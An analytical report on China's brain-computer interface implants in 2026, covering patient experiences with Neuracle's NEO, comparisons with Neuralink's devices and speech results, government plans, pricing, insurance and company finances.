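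Lin and colleagues found no significant link between people's willingness to consider surgery and either the severity of their disability or how much function the implant offered. They conclude that simple early devices could still find users. They may be right, but their sample was so small that it could have missed a real effect, and willingness rose from 70% for a basic grip to 82% for fine control of the arm. If the same people answered both questions, about one in eight wanted more than a basic grip before they would consider surgery.

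A bigger problem is that the researchers asked people to imagine an implant that had already restored the function. A real patient has to accept the operation without knowing whether it will work. Among the respondents, 77% mentioned worries about surgical complications and 62% about long-term use and durability. Lin and colleagues expect far fewer people to go ahead than the answers imply, because people often don't act on their stated intentions about their health. Their respondents may also be keener than most, since many were probably already active in their rehabilitation.

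*High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (2017) cites two older surveys of people with spinal cord injuries that also found considerable interest in implants. In one, more than half said they would "definitely" or "very likely" have surgery for an implant. In the other, people with high neck injuries favoured a wireless implant over a scalp cap with wires by 52% to 39%, though some of them may have chosen the implant mainly to avoid the wires.

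### Living with NEO

In October 2026, Jianwen Zixun published interviews with three people, identified by pseudonyms, who were among the first in China to receive an implant. All three had high spinal cord injuries and had received NEO more than a year earlier. Xiaoyuan can lift a full bottle of water to his mouth with his bare hand, but he cannot use chopsticks. Bai Xin grips her toothbrush more firmly and can pick up a paper cup with one hand instead of two, but she still straps a spoon or fork to her hand at meals. Li Rong could already eat and wash before the operation. He most wanted to dress himself, but he still cannot pull up heavier trousers.

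Wang Yihe, the Xuanwu neurosurgeon, told Jianwen Zixun that NEO begins with grasping because it is a coarse movement that recovers more easily than finer ones, and because starting there was a way to reach approval and the clinic sooner. That is a sensible way to develop a device, but the first product therefore reflects what was achievable as much as what patients most wanted.

Xiaoyuan most wants to go out freely. He uses a catheter, and his family has to help him with it because he can't move his fingers. He says that if he could manage the catheter himself, he would buy a motor for his wheelchair and go everywhere. The survey treated hand function and bladder control as separate items, but for him better hand function would also solve much of the bladder problem.

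Dong, one of Huashan's early NEO patients, could write a wobbly "thank you" a year after surgery. When 上海科技 asked him about the biggest change in two years, he first mentioned his bladder and bowels. He has not used a catheter since the operation. NEO's training does not target these functions, and its developers do not judge the device by them. Xiaoyuan also began to notice a full bladder a few minutes earlier, but he has been taking medicine since a urinary infection and can't tell whether the implant or the medicine helped. If the effect is real, it could matter more to patients than the ability to grip, so it is worth measuring properly.

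Xu, the first commercial patient, can lift things and pour water with the glove, but he told Yicai that he wants to move each finger separately and control more devices directly with his brain. He also wants lighter equipment that he can take out of the house.

Wang says that patients train for two to four hours a day on average. Bai Xin grew impatient after six months but carried on because no other rehabilitation was bringing her any progress. Xiaoyuan stopped for two months after finding that he could no longer lift a wooden block and a beer can that he had managed earlier. An engineer suggested that stiff muscles had been clamping his hand around them, and that training had loosened the muscles. He later got stronger, but he returned a glove that Neuracle sent for his left hand because some of the new exercises needed another person's help. He has given himself a year and may then give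 up.

Needing help is a wider problem for devices meant to make people independent. In Science Friday's *China’s booming biotech, from a brain implant to drug discovery* (2026), *Wired* journalist Emily Mullin described a trial participant who could not switch on or calibrate his implant system, so an engineer visited every week to set it up.

### What voice control and eye tracking cannot do

Minmin Luo directs the Chinese Institute for Brain Research, which helped develop Beinao-1. At a conference in Beijing on 21 November 2026, he said of his field, "Now that we can do it, the question is: so what?" Liu Qiyu reports that Luo said people with high-level paralysis may care more about basic bodily functions, standing or walking than about moving a cursor. Luo also said that companies must show that implants can do things that voice commands and eye tracking cannot.

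Luo has an interest in this view of patients' priorities because it favours his institute's device, Beinao-1, which doctors at Xuanwu are using in a walking trial, over rivals that specialise in cursor control. But the survey answers broadly support him, and Beinao-1 would have to pass the same test.

Most people with a neck injury can still talk, and many can already run a computer by voice. The man without limbs who received a penetrating implant in March 2025 could play Chinese chess and racing games within three weeks. China Daily's *China's BMI tech reaches new heights* compares his control to using a laptop's touchpad. That is impressive, but he cannot use a touchpad, so voice control is the more useful comparison. He could play chess without the implant by calling out his moves. The racing game is better evidence that the implant helps him, because spoken commands are too slow for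 steering.

Voice commands could presumably also open and close a powered glove, but neither voice control nor eye tracking can restore movement in a bare hand. The improvement that NEO's users show without the glove is therefore Neuracle's best answer to Luo's question, provided that the implant, and not just the training, caused it.

The case is different for people who have lost their speech. *Innovation, Adaptation, and Human Dignity in Assistive Robotics in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* summarises research that found quality of life in ALS to be largely independent of physical function. Speech is the exception, and even mild impairment is associated with a lower quality of life. People who can no longer speak clearly but can still control their eyes can type with an eye tracker, without surgery. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* notes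 that eye trackers are easier to obtain than BCIs, but cites studies in which BCIs were more accurate and easier to use.

An implant may also restore more of a voice than typed text can. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that a UC Davis system turned a 46-year-old man's brain signals directly into speech. A 58-year-old trained singer, whose voice ALS had gradually silenced, sang a musical scale through the same kind of system. Outside experts said the technology still needed real-time tests and a fully implantable version. For Casey Harrell, much of the value is in ordinary talk. 快科技's *渐冻症患者植入脑机接口2年 用意识说出了196万个单词* (2026) reports that he uses his implant system to chat and joke with his seven-year-old daughter and to play sound effects.

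Developers' argument for implants is strongest for people who have neither usable speech nor reliable eye control. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* points out that existing aids depend on a movement the person can repeat reliably. Many people with advanced ALS have no such movement, but an implant may still work for them because it reads the brain's signals directly. Since they have almost no alternative, even a slow implant that only lets them answer yes or no could be a large gain. The Dutch woman with ALS depended on her implant once eye tracking stopped working for her.

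But her case also shows that *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation* goes too far in describing BCIs as usable throughout the disease, because her implant eventually became unreliable too. Timing the surgery is also difficult, because a person who can no longer communicate cannot easily consent to it or take part in training. Doctors may therefore have to operate while an eye tracker still works, so the patient takes on the risks well before the benefit. The decision to have an implant could also affect other decisions, such as whether to have a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe that allows long-term ventilation. Someone who expects to be able to communicate may be more willing to live on a ventilator.

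Most users whom Chinese developers have presented to the public are not in this group. Patients with neck injuries can generally speak. Li, the woman with two StairMed implants, can still make sounds, and press accounts do not describe how well she controls her eyes. Her results may show that an implant is faster than an eye tracker, but not yet that it works for someone who has lost both speech and eye control.

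### The users the public hears from

Li taught young children and ran marathons before she became ill. Speaking through her implants in a copy of her old voice, she told reporters that she had something to look forward to again and no longer feared the disease. She can also talk to her family through a phone app. China Science Daily and Xinhua word her remark about fear differently, so at least one of them may have paraphrased it. She made these remarks less than three months after surgery, at an event her medical team had organised, though there is no reason to doubt her relief.

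Hospitals, companies and officials have chosen many of the users who speak in public. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *Brain-computer interface technology helps paralyzed man recover* (2024) presented Dong's progress a month after his operation. Neuracle's product and marketing director took part in his interview two years later. She told him that NEO's first patient could now lift his legs, and Dong replied that he was sure he would improve too. In Nanjing, a 53-year-old man named Guo can drink unaided a year after surgery and is learning to use a spoon. But his surgeon provides most of the account in the Yangtse Evening Post (2026), including the judgement that Guo's right hand has made a "qualitative leap".

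These users may be truthful and still give a misleading picture of how well implants usually work. If an implant greatly helped one patient in five, a company with 40 patients would have eight excellent stories to tell, and the public would hear nothing about the other 32. Users may also hesitate to complain because they depend on the company for repairs and new gloves, and many are grateful to their doctors. Dong, for example, says that going to Huashan feels like coming home.

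Disappointing results have tended to come out in other ways. An anonymous neurologist told the Economic Observer about a stroke patient he had operated on more than a year earlier. The man can now walk along a corridor holding a rail, but he can grip only thick objects and still can't look after himself. Dozens of paralysed people then asked the neurologist for the same operation, but he refused them all because the implant's signals had not been good enough.

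Success stories also influence who has surgery next. Xu decided to try NEO after seeing how well Dong had done. The man in Xuanwu's walking trial began looking for a hospital after seeing a video of a Huashan patient lifting bricks and dumbbells. He now posts videos of himself walking, and strangers contact him about them. Li Rong had wondered whether a hole in his skull was worth it if the implant did nothing, or helped only one hand. His doctor showed him a video of an earlier patient lifting a leg, and he decided to take the risk, hoping for some recovery in his legs, bladder and bowels.

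Many patients arrive at Wang's clinic believing an implant will make them normal again, and he spends part of each session lowering their expectations. He compares today's implants to the brick-sized mobile phones of the 1980s, in that patients can take one now or wait for something better.

Xuanwu has begun a study that follows NEO's users for another year. Its researchers could ask all of them, including those who have stopped training, which daily tasks they now do alone, how many hours they practise and whether they would have the operation again. Users would find it easier to say they would not have it again if the interviewer came from outside the hospital and the company.

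## Chinese implants compared with Neuralink

Journalists usually compare Chinese implants with those of Neuralink, Elon Musk's American company. At the end of 2026, Neuralink has no product on sale and appears to have fewer long-term patients than three of the Chinese developers. But its implant has more electrodes than theirs, and its first speech results are fast.

### Neuralink at the end of 2026

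Reuters reported that Neuralink had 21 participants on 28 January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. The seven in Britain all had surgery at one London hospital between October and December 2025, according to UCLH's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. In November 2026 the company put its total at more than 30, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. It has also run trials in the United States and Canada, and Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a partner hospital in Abu Dhabi.

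Neuralink added about one person a month from January to November, far from the "high-volume production" in the title of The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push*. But regulators limit how many people can join an early trial, so the number of participants is weak evidence of how many implants the company could make.

Neuralink's surgery is unusual because a robot inserts the electrode threads, which are finer than a human hair. In earlier operations, surgeons first opened the dura, the membrane around the brain. In June 2026, for the first time in its trials, Neuralink inserted the threads through the dura without opening it. Less cutting could make the operation quicker and easier to repeat at many hospitals, though one procedure isn't enough to establish that it is safer. Chinese suppliers are working on similar equipment. Yicai Global reports that exhibitors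 at a Shanghai conference in December showed surgical robots and chips with 1,024 channels, but exhibiting equipment is a much earlier stage than using it in patients.

The US regulator has allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, which is the American counterpart of a registration trial. People with ALS may be eligible. The company did not announce how many people will take part or for how long. Silverman points out that permission to run the trial does not allow Neuralink to sell the device. If LINK follows each person for a year, it cannot finish before late 2027.

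Neuralink calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. This claim and the claim that NEO is the first BCI on the market both depend on a narrow definition of BCI that leaves out implants for epilepsy.

### Neuralink's speech trial and its use of AI

Neuralink is testing speech separately, in a feasibility trial called VOICE. It plans to enrol six people at one hospital in Dallas, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *VOICE*, a copy of the registration. Participants must have severe speech impairment and limited use of their arms, and they cannot have poorly controlled seizures. The woman in NeuroXess's published speech study could not have joined, because she could speak and needed surgery for her epilepsy.

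*ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes a video in which Neuralink showed its third VOICE participant, a man with ALS named Terry. The first performance figures followed in October. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (IT之家, 2026) reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The company has not published a full paper or described the task.

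How good Neuralink's 5.8% word error rate is depends heavily on the task. If the participant was talking freely and errors were independent, about 53% of 10.7-word sentences would be entirely correct. Casey Harrell, the UC Davis participant, got almost exactly that share right at the first attempt in free conversation at home, at 56 words a minute. In that case, Neuralink's participant would have matched his accuracy at a higher speed.

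If the participant was reading sentences from a screen, the result is less remarkable, because Harrell eventually did better in such tests. But when Harrell was new to his implant, he got 90.2% of words right with a vocabulary of the same size, so the participant's 94.2% in the first week would still be a strong start.

Neither the trial registration nor the published accounts of the October result mention an LLM. The system very probably uses some kind of language model, since academic systems with vocabularies of this size do, but it could be an n-gram model, an LLM or both. By contrast, the Huashan team that tested StairMed's speech implants has disclosed that the last step of its decoding uses an LLM.

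In October 2026 Neuralink reported training a different kind of large model on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings. That is about seven times as many hours as the Beijing researchers used for their similar model, iBrain. Neuralink says the model kept its decoders working for weeks without recalibration.

Some participants also use LLMs as assistants. Bradford Smith, Neuralink's first participant with ALS, has used Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, to help draft replies. Smith controls the cursor through the implant. Grok supplies wording but does not decode his brain signals.

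### The devices side by side

| | Neuralink | NeuroXess | Neuracle (NEO) | NeuCyber (Beinao-1) | StairMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 1,024 on 64 flexible threads | 256 on a flexible film | 8 contacts | 128 channels | 256 channels per speech implant, on flexible electrodes |
| Position | In the brain tissue | On the brain, beneath the dura | Outside the dura | Outside the dura | In the brain tissue |
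| Power and data | Wireless; rechargeable battery in the skull implant | Wireless; rechargeable battery in the chest | Wireless; powered through a coil | Wireless; power source not described | Wireless; power source not described |
| Long-term patients | Over 30 | About 6 | At least 48 | 44 | 42 |
| Purpose | Device control; speech in a separate trial | Hand movement; speech in research | Grasping with a powered glove | Speech and movement | Device control; speech in a separate trial |
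| Best published result | Early speech data from a conference | 73.1% of characters correct in a live test | Grasp detected with 94% accuracy in one patient | Press reports only | Press reports only |
| Best announced result | 11.32 bits a second; 75 words a minute with 5.8% of words wrong | 5.2 bits a second; 300 characters a minute, accuracy not given | All 32 trial patients grasped better with the glove | 52% accuracy on a limited word list | 6.3 bits a second; over 95% of characters correct at about 80 a minute |
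| Approval | Pivotal trial open | Registration trial since July 2026 | On sale since 2026 | Registration trial fully enrolled | Registration stage not given |

The number of electrodes in each implant depends partly on its task. NEO's task is simple enough for eight electrodes, and that simplicity partly explains why it reached the market first. Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes should provide far more detail about movement, but they sample a small area, and their threads can slip out, as they did in its first patient. NeuroXess's film has a quarter as many electrodes as Neuralink's implant but covers more of the speech area.

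Neuralink's 11.32 bits a second is more than twice NeuroXess's 5.2 and nearly twice StairMed's 6.3. If Neuralink and NeuroXess both used a grid of 900 targets, Neuralink's user made about 69 net selections a minute and NeuroXess's about 32. But Neuralink calls its figure a record, so it is presumably the best result from all its participants in nearly three years of trials, while NeuroXess's came from one patient after 17 days of training. The gap between the averages for each company's patients could be smaller or larger.

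In *Think Fast*, another American company, Paradromics, reports a much higher rate for its penetrating implant, over 200 bits a second, and compares this with Neuralink's early results. The company measured the rate in sheep, by playing tones and decoding which ones the animals had heard. This is a reasonable test of how much information the electrodes can pick up, but it doesn't show how quickly a person could choose targets or words, so the figure doesn't belong in a ranking with the others.

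### Who counts as a patient

NeuroXess has been credited with more than 50 implants and also with six paralysed patients, and both figures can be right. The company counted 54 exploratory cases by December 2025, but it put its first fully implanted system into a patient only that October, so nearly all the earlier cases must have involved other devices. The earlier participants it has described in detail had epilepsy or a brain tumour, and the woman in its published study had the electrodes for only 13 days.

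The national total also suggests that most of the 54 were temporary. Roughly 120 people in China have long-term implants, and Neuracle, NeuCyber and StairMed's patients already account for all of them. Another 50 would bring the total to around 180. NeuroXess does not appear to have published a breakdown, but most of the 54 almost certainly had electrodes for only a short time around other brain surgery.

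Excluding temporary implants from the count moves NeuroXess from first place to last. Companies can learn from these implants how to place electrodes and train decoders, but the implants provide no evidence about batteries, scarring or use at home.

| What is counted | Order |
|---|---|
| Everyone who has had the electrodes | NeuroXess (over 50), Neuracle (at least 48), NeuCyber (44), StairMed (42), Neuralink (over 30) |
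| Long-term implants | Neuracle (at least 48), NeuCyber (44), StairMed (42), Neuralink (over 30), NeuroXess (about 6) |
| Long-term implants with penetrating electrodes | StairMed (42), Neuralink (over 30) |
| Commercial patients | Neuracle (14), all others (0) |
| Combined time since implantation | Neuracle (over 32 years), Neuralink (about 22), NeuCyber (19), StairMed (14) |

Neuracle's 48 patients include 32 from the registration trial, 14 commercial patients and at least two who received NEO earlier. Only the 14 show that hospitals will prescribe the device outside a trial. Neuralink and the other three Chinese companies have no commercial patients.

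Companies that started early do better in the last row of the table. The 21 people who had Neuralink implants in January accumulated about 16 years of implant time between then and the end of October. The 12 who already had implants in September 2025 add another four years from before January, and the first two participants add nearly three from before that September. The total of about 23 years assumes that nobody had an implant removed, but it leaves out everyone who joined after January. Neuralink therefore probably has more long-term experience than NeuCyber or StairMed, despite having fewer patients. Neuracle is still ahead, because all 32 people in its trial have passed 12 months.

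The ranking is different for speech. Neuralink had at least three people in its speech trial by September 2026, while StairMed's speech trial has one and press reports describe one Beinao-1 speech patient. All these numbers are so small that one more operation could change the ranking.

Comparing China's 120 patients with Neuralink's 30 would be misleading because it sets a whole country against one company. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) described Neuralink as the leader in funding and media attention but far behind earlier entrants to the market. American universities were implanting people two decades before Neuralink did. Including devices worn on the head would give China at least several hundred thousand users, according to figures Yicai Global reports from the December conference, but that total would not show how many people have had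 implant surgery.

### The case that China leads

The best argument that China is ahead is that it has approved long-term use of an implant that decodes intended movement, and the US has not. NEO has also passed a registration trial, while LINK has only begun a comparable one. These facts show that China leads in bringing a product to patients, but they don't show that it leads in decoding.

Several Chinese companies are also operating on people quickly. StairMed's trials grew from 23 cases in August 2026 to 42 in October, while Neuralink took most of the year to add about ten. NEO's registration trial alone ran at 11 centres. Neuralink lists partner hospitals in London and five other cities. Having more patients and hospitals should help Chinese teams find rare complications and learn which patients benefit, but only if they publish every patient's results.

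Supporters of the Chinese industry also point to lower costs and state support. Nobody can yet compare the price of NEO with that of Neuralink's implant, which isn't for sale. State support may well explain why Chinese companies have moved quickly, but it doesn't show how much progress they have made. It isn't unique to China either, as the US government paid for part of the work with Harrell, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*.

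### The case that the United States leads

American researchers are clearly ahead in published speech results, but most of the evidence comes from universities, not Neuralink. According to a column on 虎嗅网, in 2023 a Stanford team decoded 62 words a minute with 23.8% of words wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute. Both participants had lost normal speech. The San Francisco team used surface electrodes, which is encouraging for NeuroXess because its film is the same general type. Since then, Harrell has used his implant at home for nearly two years, and no Chinese team has published anything similar.

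According to the same column, Neuralink's main strength is that it makes the electrodes, robot, wireless link and decoding software itself. This is a fair point, because Harrell's system is wired and bulky, so the university with the best record has no product that many people could take home. Neuralink's device is more practical, but there is much less evidence of how well it decodes speech.

Synchron, an American company, makes an implant that requires less surgery than those of Neuralink or the Chinese companies. Its electrodes reach the motor cortex through a vein, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. The signal is weaker as a result, and Paradromics puts the information rate of such devices orders of magnitude below that of its own.

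The closest comparison is between Neuralink's speech result and that of Li, the woman with two StairMed implants. Neuralink's participant reached 75 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary English. Li reached 80 characters a minute when she tried to speak aloud and 110 when she spoke silently, which is 32% and 44% of normal speed if ordinary Mandarin runs at 250 characters a minute. But Chinese press reports also give normal speech as just over 150 characters a minute, which would put Li at up to 53% and 73%, ahead of Neuralink's participant.

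Accuracy is also hard to rank. When Li tries to speak aloud, 95% of characters are correct. Mandarin words average roughly one and a half characters, so about 93% of her words would be correct, compared with 94.2% for Neuralink's participant. In silent speech, about 85% of Li's words would be correct. Li was composing her own sentences after more than a month of training, while Neuralink's participant was in the first week of an unspecified task.

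A fairer comparison would be between each person's speed with the implant and their speed with the best aid they already had. This would largely remove the effect of the difference between the languages. Harrell was about nine times as fast with his implant as with a head-controlled mouse. Neuralink and Li's team could each run a similar test with an eye tracker in an afternoon.

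## Government plans, prices and investment

China's ministries, provinces and cities have set targets for BCIs up to 2030, and investors invested nearly four times as much in the sector in the first eight and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Patients have seen much less change. The only implant on sale costs 475,000 yuan (about US$70,000), and public health insurance doesn't cover it.

### What the national plans require

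Seven state bodies published a national plan for BCIs in August 2025. The newspaper 重庆商报 lists them as the ministries of industry and education, the National Development and Reform Commission (the main economic planning agency), the National Health Commission, the commission that oversees state-owned companies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the NMPA. The list does not include the National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public health insurance, although few patients could afford an implant without insurance.

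The plan aims to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies, bring electrodes and chips to "internationally advanced levels", and form two or three industrial clusters by 2027, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It also aims to develop two or three companies with global influence by 2030. None of these targets specifies a number of approved implants or patients treated.

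The plan places more requirements on government departments than on companies. According to the news site 环球网, departments are to draw up standards for products, services and testing, and to regulate how companies handle users' data. The plan supports leading firms that form research consortia or take on major state projects, and encourages them to open up their algorithm frameworks and shared data. A developer can keep all its recordings to itself without breaking any rule, although pooling recordings would be a quick way to find out whether a decoder trained on some patients works for others.

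The plan also covers more than implants. It calls for faster adoption in manufacturing and consumer goods as well as health care, according to the English summary from China's State Council. Few people would have brain surgery for factory work or a consumer product, so those parts of the plan must mainly concern headsets.

BCIs also appear in the outline of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, and that year's government work report calls them a future industry. Xinhua's *China's brain-computer interface sector achieves accelerating progress* (2026) describes the aim as turning the sector into a new engine of growth. These documents guide where ministries, local governments and state investors put their effort, but they don't oblige companies to act. Shenzhen Capital Group, a state-owned investor, cited the five-year plan when it explained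 its investment in NeuroXess.

The NMPA's rules affect developers more directly. In June 2026 it issued guiding principles on classifying and naming BCI devices. The principles are advice to applicants and reviewers, not law, but a device's class has binding consequences because nobody may sell a Class III implant without the NMPA's approval.

A generic name, such as "cardiac pacemaker", describes a type of product. NEO's is "implantable brain-computer interface hand motor function compensation system". The device that NeuroXess has put into special review has the same name in Chinese, according to STAR Market Daily (2026), although NEO has eight contacts outside the dura and the NeuroXess device has a film of electrodes beneath it. A doctor can tell from the name what the device is for and that it needs surgery, but not where the electrodes go. The name helpfully omits "invasive" and "semi-invasive",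 which Chinese sources use inconsistently.

The plan for pilot use in leading hospitals has a weaker official basis. China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026) reports that China plans to start using Beinao-1 in qualified top-tier hospitals by 2027 and to have clinical guidelines and technical standards by 2030. The timetable for the device came from Zhang Lei, general manager of its maker, NeuCyber. Until a ministry publishes the plan, it is safer to treat it as a developer's goal than as an instruction to hospitals. The timing is also tight, because NeuCyber doesn't intend to apply for approval until 2027. If the NMPA has not approved Beinao-1 by then, hospitals could use it only for research.

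### Local targets

Local governments have set more specific goals. Sichuan wants its hospitals to perform 3,000 invasive BCI operations a year by 2030, according to 环球网's *脑机接口产业迎爆发!2027市场规模将超55亿*. That is more than eight a day, and when the province set the target, it was still hoping to speed up its first such operation. About 120 people in China have long-term implants, and surgeons have been implanting the commercial version of NEO about once every ten days.

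Neuro Space, an industrial cluster in Shanghai, opened in June 2025. China Daily's *Shanghai gears up to sharpen BCI edge* (2026) reports that it is expected to have ten industry leaders by 2030, whereas the national plan's goal is only two or three companies with global influence. The two standards may well differ, but ten leaders in one cluster is still a lot to expect in five years.

Fujian's goals for 2027 are more modest. 福建省科学技术厅's *福建省脑机接口科技产业发展行动计划（2026—2030年）* (2026) aims for at least five innovative small companies, two provincial research platforms and a joint laboratory with Taiwan. The six departments that issued the plan include the provincial drug regulator but not the insurance authority. In Nanjing, the city's medical insurance bureau and its disabled persons' federation both signed 南京市科学技术局's *南京市推进脑机接口产业创新突破行动方案（2026-2030年）* (2025). This gives a say to bodies that know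 what treatment costs and what disabled people want, though it doesn't commit anyone to paying for an implant.

### From approval to insurance

Approval lets a company sell an implant, but patients may still be unable to afford it. Several separate decisions determine who can buy it and who pays.

| Step | What it does | NEO's position |
|---|---|---|
| Special review | Gives the company closer contact with the regulator | Entered in August 2024 |
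| NMPA approval | Allows sale for a stated use | Approved in March 2026 |
| Price item | Lets a hospital charge for the procedure | National items exist |
| Device code and provincial listing | Let hospitals identify and buy the device through official purchasing platforms | Listed in 27 provinces |
| Insurance coverage | Makes the public insurance fund pay part of the bill | Not covered, nationally or locally |

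Special review is for products with core patents and clear clinical value, according to Nexithon Technologies. It can save a company time, but it does not directly affect what patients pay.

Public hospitals in China need an approved price item to charge for a procedure. Before any implant was on sale, the insurance authority created items for implanting a BCI and for fitting one. The broker Xiangcai Securities expected this to let hospitals start charging soon after a device was approved, 环球网 reported in August 2025.

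Provinces set the fees for BCI procedures. In March 2025, Hubei set them at 6,552 yuan for implanting an invasive BCI and 3,139 yuan for removing one. The fees cover the procedure but not the device, and a patient would also have to pay for scans, anaesthesia and the hospital stay.

A device code is an identification number in the insurance authority's catalogue of medical supplies. Hospitals use it for ordering and billing, so a device generally needs one before a province will list it for purchase. Patients may still pay the full cost of a device that has a code, a listed price and buyers, so an announcement that an implant has an "insurance code" does not mean that insurance will pay for it.

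NEO's listed price is 475,000 yuan a set, and neither national nor local basic insurance covers it, Beijing Business Today reported, citing Neuracle's reply to the Shanghai stock exchange. Average disposable income in China was about 41,300 yuan per person in 2024, so one set costs more than 11 years of that income. Hubei's fee for the implantation is only 1.4% of the device's price, so insurance that covered the operation alone would barely reduce what patients pay.

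A patient therefore faces a bill of 475,000 yuan plus hospital costs, unless a charity, a private insurer or the company pays part of it. The amounts the first commercial patients paid do not seem to be public, and neither does the price of rehabilitation, which could be high because the trial patients trained for six hours a day.

The insurance authority has good reason to hesitate. NEO's registration trial used 32 devices, and 26 patients improved significantly without the glove. At the listed price, the devices would cost about 585,000 yuan for each patient who improved. Some of that improvement may have come from training rather than the implant, so the cost of the implant's own benefit may be higher. A controlled trial would therefore be Neuracle's best way to persuade insurers.

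### Who is investing

BCI companies in China raised 9.5 billion yuan in 99 deals by 14 September 2026, compared with 2.4 billion in all of 2025, according to ITjuzi data reported by Yicai Global. The total covers the whole sector, including companies that make headsets or chips.

There is also an 11.6 billion yuan brain science fund, which is larger than all the deals up to September combined. But that figure is the most the fund can invest, and brain science includes much more than implants. The amount that has reached implant makers doesn't appear to be public.

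NeuroXess raised 700 million yuan on 28 October 2026, which the September total does not include. 凤凰网科技's *脑虎科技完成7亿元B轮融资，中国首款半侵入式脑机接口进入三类医疗器械注册临床* (2026) lists the lead investors as Shenzhen Capital Group, Qinzhi Capital and SDIC Juli, which belongs to a state investment group. IDG Capital, CoStone Capital, Huangpu Investment, the chip investor China Fortune-Tech and Jiangxi Financial Holding also took part, and two earlier investors, Shanda and Zhongping Capital, continued their support. Jiangxi province owns Jiangxi Financial Holding, and NeuroXess is building its factory there, so the province stands to gain from both the jobs and the shares.

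The money will pay for the registration trial, the factory and next-generation products, which NeuroXess says include a speech implant, a vision implant and work that combines BCIs with AI. The device closest to sale is for hand movement, so investors drawn by the Mandarin demonstrations may have to wait considerably longer for a speech product.

NeuroXess also says it has completed 65 clinical cases, up from 54 in December 2025. As with the earlier total, most were probably temporary implants.

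TechNode's *Brain-computer interface startup NeuroXess raises RMB 700 million in Series B funding* (2026) puts the factory's planned capacity at 10,000 systems a year. At NEO's price, selling that many would bring in 4.75 billion yuan a year. According to Xinhua, consultants under the industry ministry expect the entire Chinese BCI market, including headsets, to be worth only 6.14 billion yuan in 2028. For the factory to run at full capacity making implants, the price would have to fall a long way or the market would have to grow much faster than expected.

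Tao Hu, NeuroXess's founder, defended building the factory before approval in an interview with the Beijing News (2026). He said production lines take so long to plan, build and test that a company that waited for approval might be unable to get the chips it needed. Suppliers don't yet make parts specifically for BCIs because the orders are too small, and he hopes a large factory will lead them to start. The factory will also make other products, including surgical robots. These are reasonable arguments for building early but weaker ones for building so large, because a smaller line could supply the trial and the first few hundred patients.

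Neuracle, which already has a product on sale, has instead shifted its planned spending from production towards research. It plans to raise 2.5 billion yuan by listing its shares in Shanghai. Between June and September 2026, it cut the amount meant for production from 410 million to 174 million yuan and raised the amount for research from 1.54 billion to 1.776 billion.

### What a prospectus adds

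A company publishes a prospectus when it wants to sell shares to the public. In China, directors must guarantee that their listing documents contain no false statements, misleading claims or major omissions, and they accept legal liability if they do. The listing announcement of Klarity Medical (2026), a device maker in Guangzhou, includes this guarantee in the usual wording. Auditors check the accounts, and the stock exchange can ask about anything that seems unclear or too optimistic. A private company's press release does not require these guarantees or checks.

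Press coverage of NEO's approval focused on the "world first". In reviewing Neuracle's application, the Shanghai exchange asked about sales, demand and market size, and Neuracle's answers included the price, the number of sets sold and the lack of insurance coverage. The company's accounts show that NEO had brought in no revenue by the end of June 2026. All of its main business income came from products that don't need surgery, mostly equipment for recording brain signals through the scalp.

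The table gives the main figures, in millions of yuan. The research figure for the first half of 2026 is left blank.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 75 | 66 | 108 | 46 |
| Net loss | 49 | 50 | 230 | 65 |
| Research spending | 64 | 58 | 65 | |

Most of the 2025 loss was an accounting charge. Leida Finance (2026) attributes 192 million yuan of it to shares awarded to the two founders. Without the award, the loss would have been about 38 million yuan, less than the year before. The first half of 2026 is more worrying, because the company lost more than its entire revenue in six months. At the listed price, the 70 or so firm and prospective orders for NEO would bring in 33 million yuan, about half of that six-month loss, even before subtracting the cost of making the devices.

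Neuracle lists this among its risks. It expects research spending to stay high, and warns that losses could continue or grow if sales disappoint or new products fail to win approval. Its sales costs were 54% of revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 20% at similar companies. Neuracle attributes this to building a national sales network while its revenue is still small.

According to 财联社, the company is applying to list under the fifth standard of Shanghai's STAR Market, which sets no minimum for revenue or profit. It intends to sell at least a quarter of its shares for 2.5 billion yuan, which would value the company at up to about 10 billion yuan, or 93 times its 2025 revenue. That valuation depends almost entirely on its implants, which have not yet earned anything.

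Much less is known about NeuroXess's finances. Nexithon Technologies wrote that Chinese outlets had reported a prospectus filing on 16 November 2026, but this commentary is weak evidence that the prospectus exists, and the document doesn't appear to be publicly available. NeuroXess's revenue, losses and stated risks are therefore unknown. A full prospectus could also show how many of the 65 cases were long-term implants, whether any patient had a serious complication, and how the company measured its 300 characters a minute.

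Even a prospectus is written partly to sell shares. In June 2026, Liu Ying of the Hong Kong stock exchange complained about draft prospectuses with inflated language, unclear business models and flattering industry rankings. Securities Times (2026) found a vending-machine company that called itself an "AI-driven retail" business, and a hotpot chain that ranked first in its market by counting only restaurants above a certain price. A BCI company's claim to be first in a category it has defined itself deserves the same caution. Audited accounts and the list of risks are usually more useful than the opening pages.

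### Does state support help patients?

The best evidence that government support helps is the speed of NEO's progress from its first patient to its first sale, which took less than three years. The NMPA put more resources into reviewing and approving such products, according to Xinhua, and the insurance authority had price items ready before NEO was approved. State investors may also be willing to wait longer for a return, which matters because even the company with a product on sale is losing money. People with severe paralysis have few alternatives, so an unnecessary year of paperwork would harm them.

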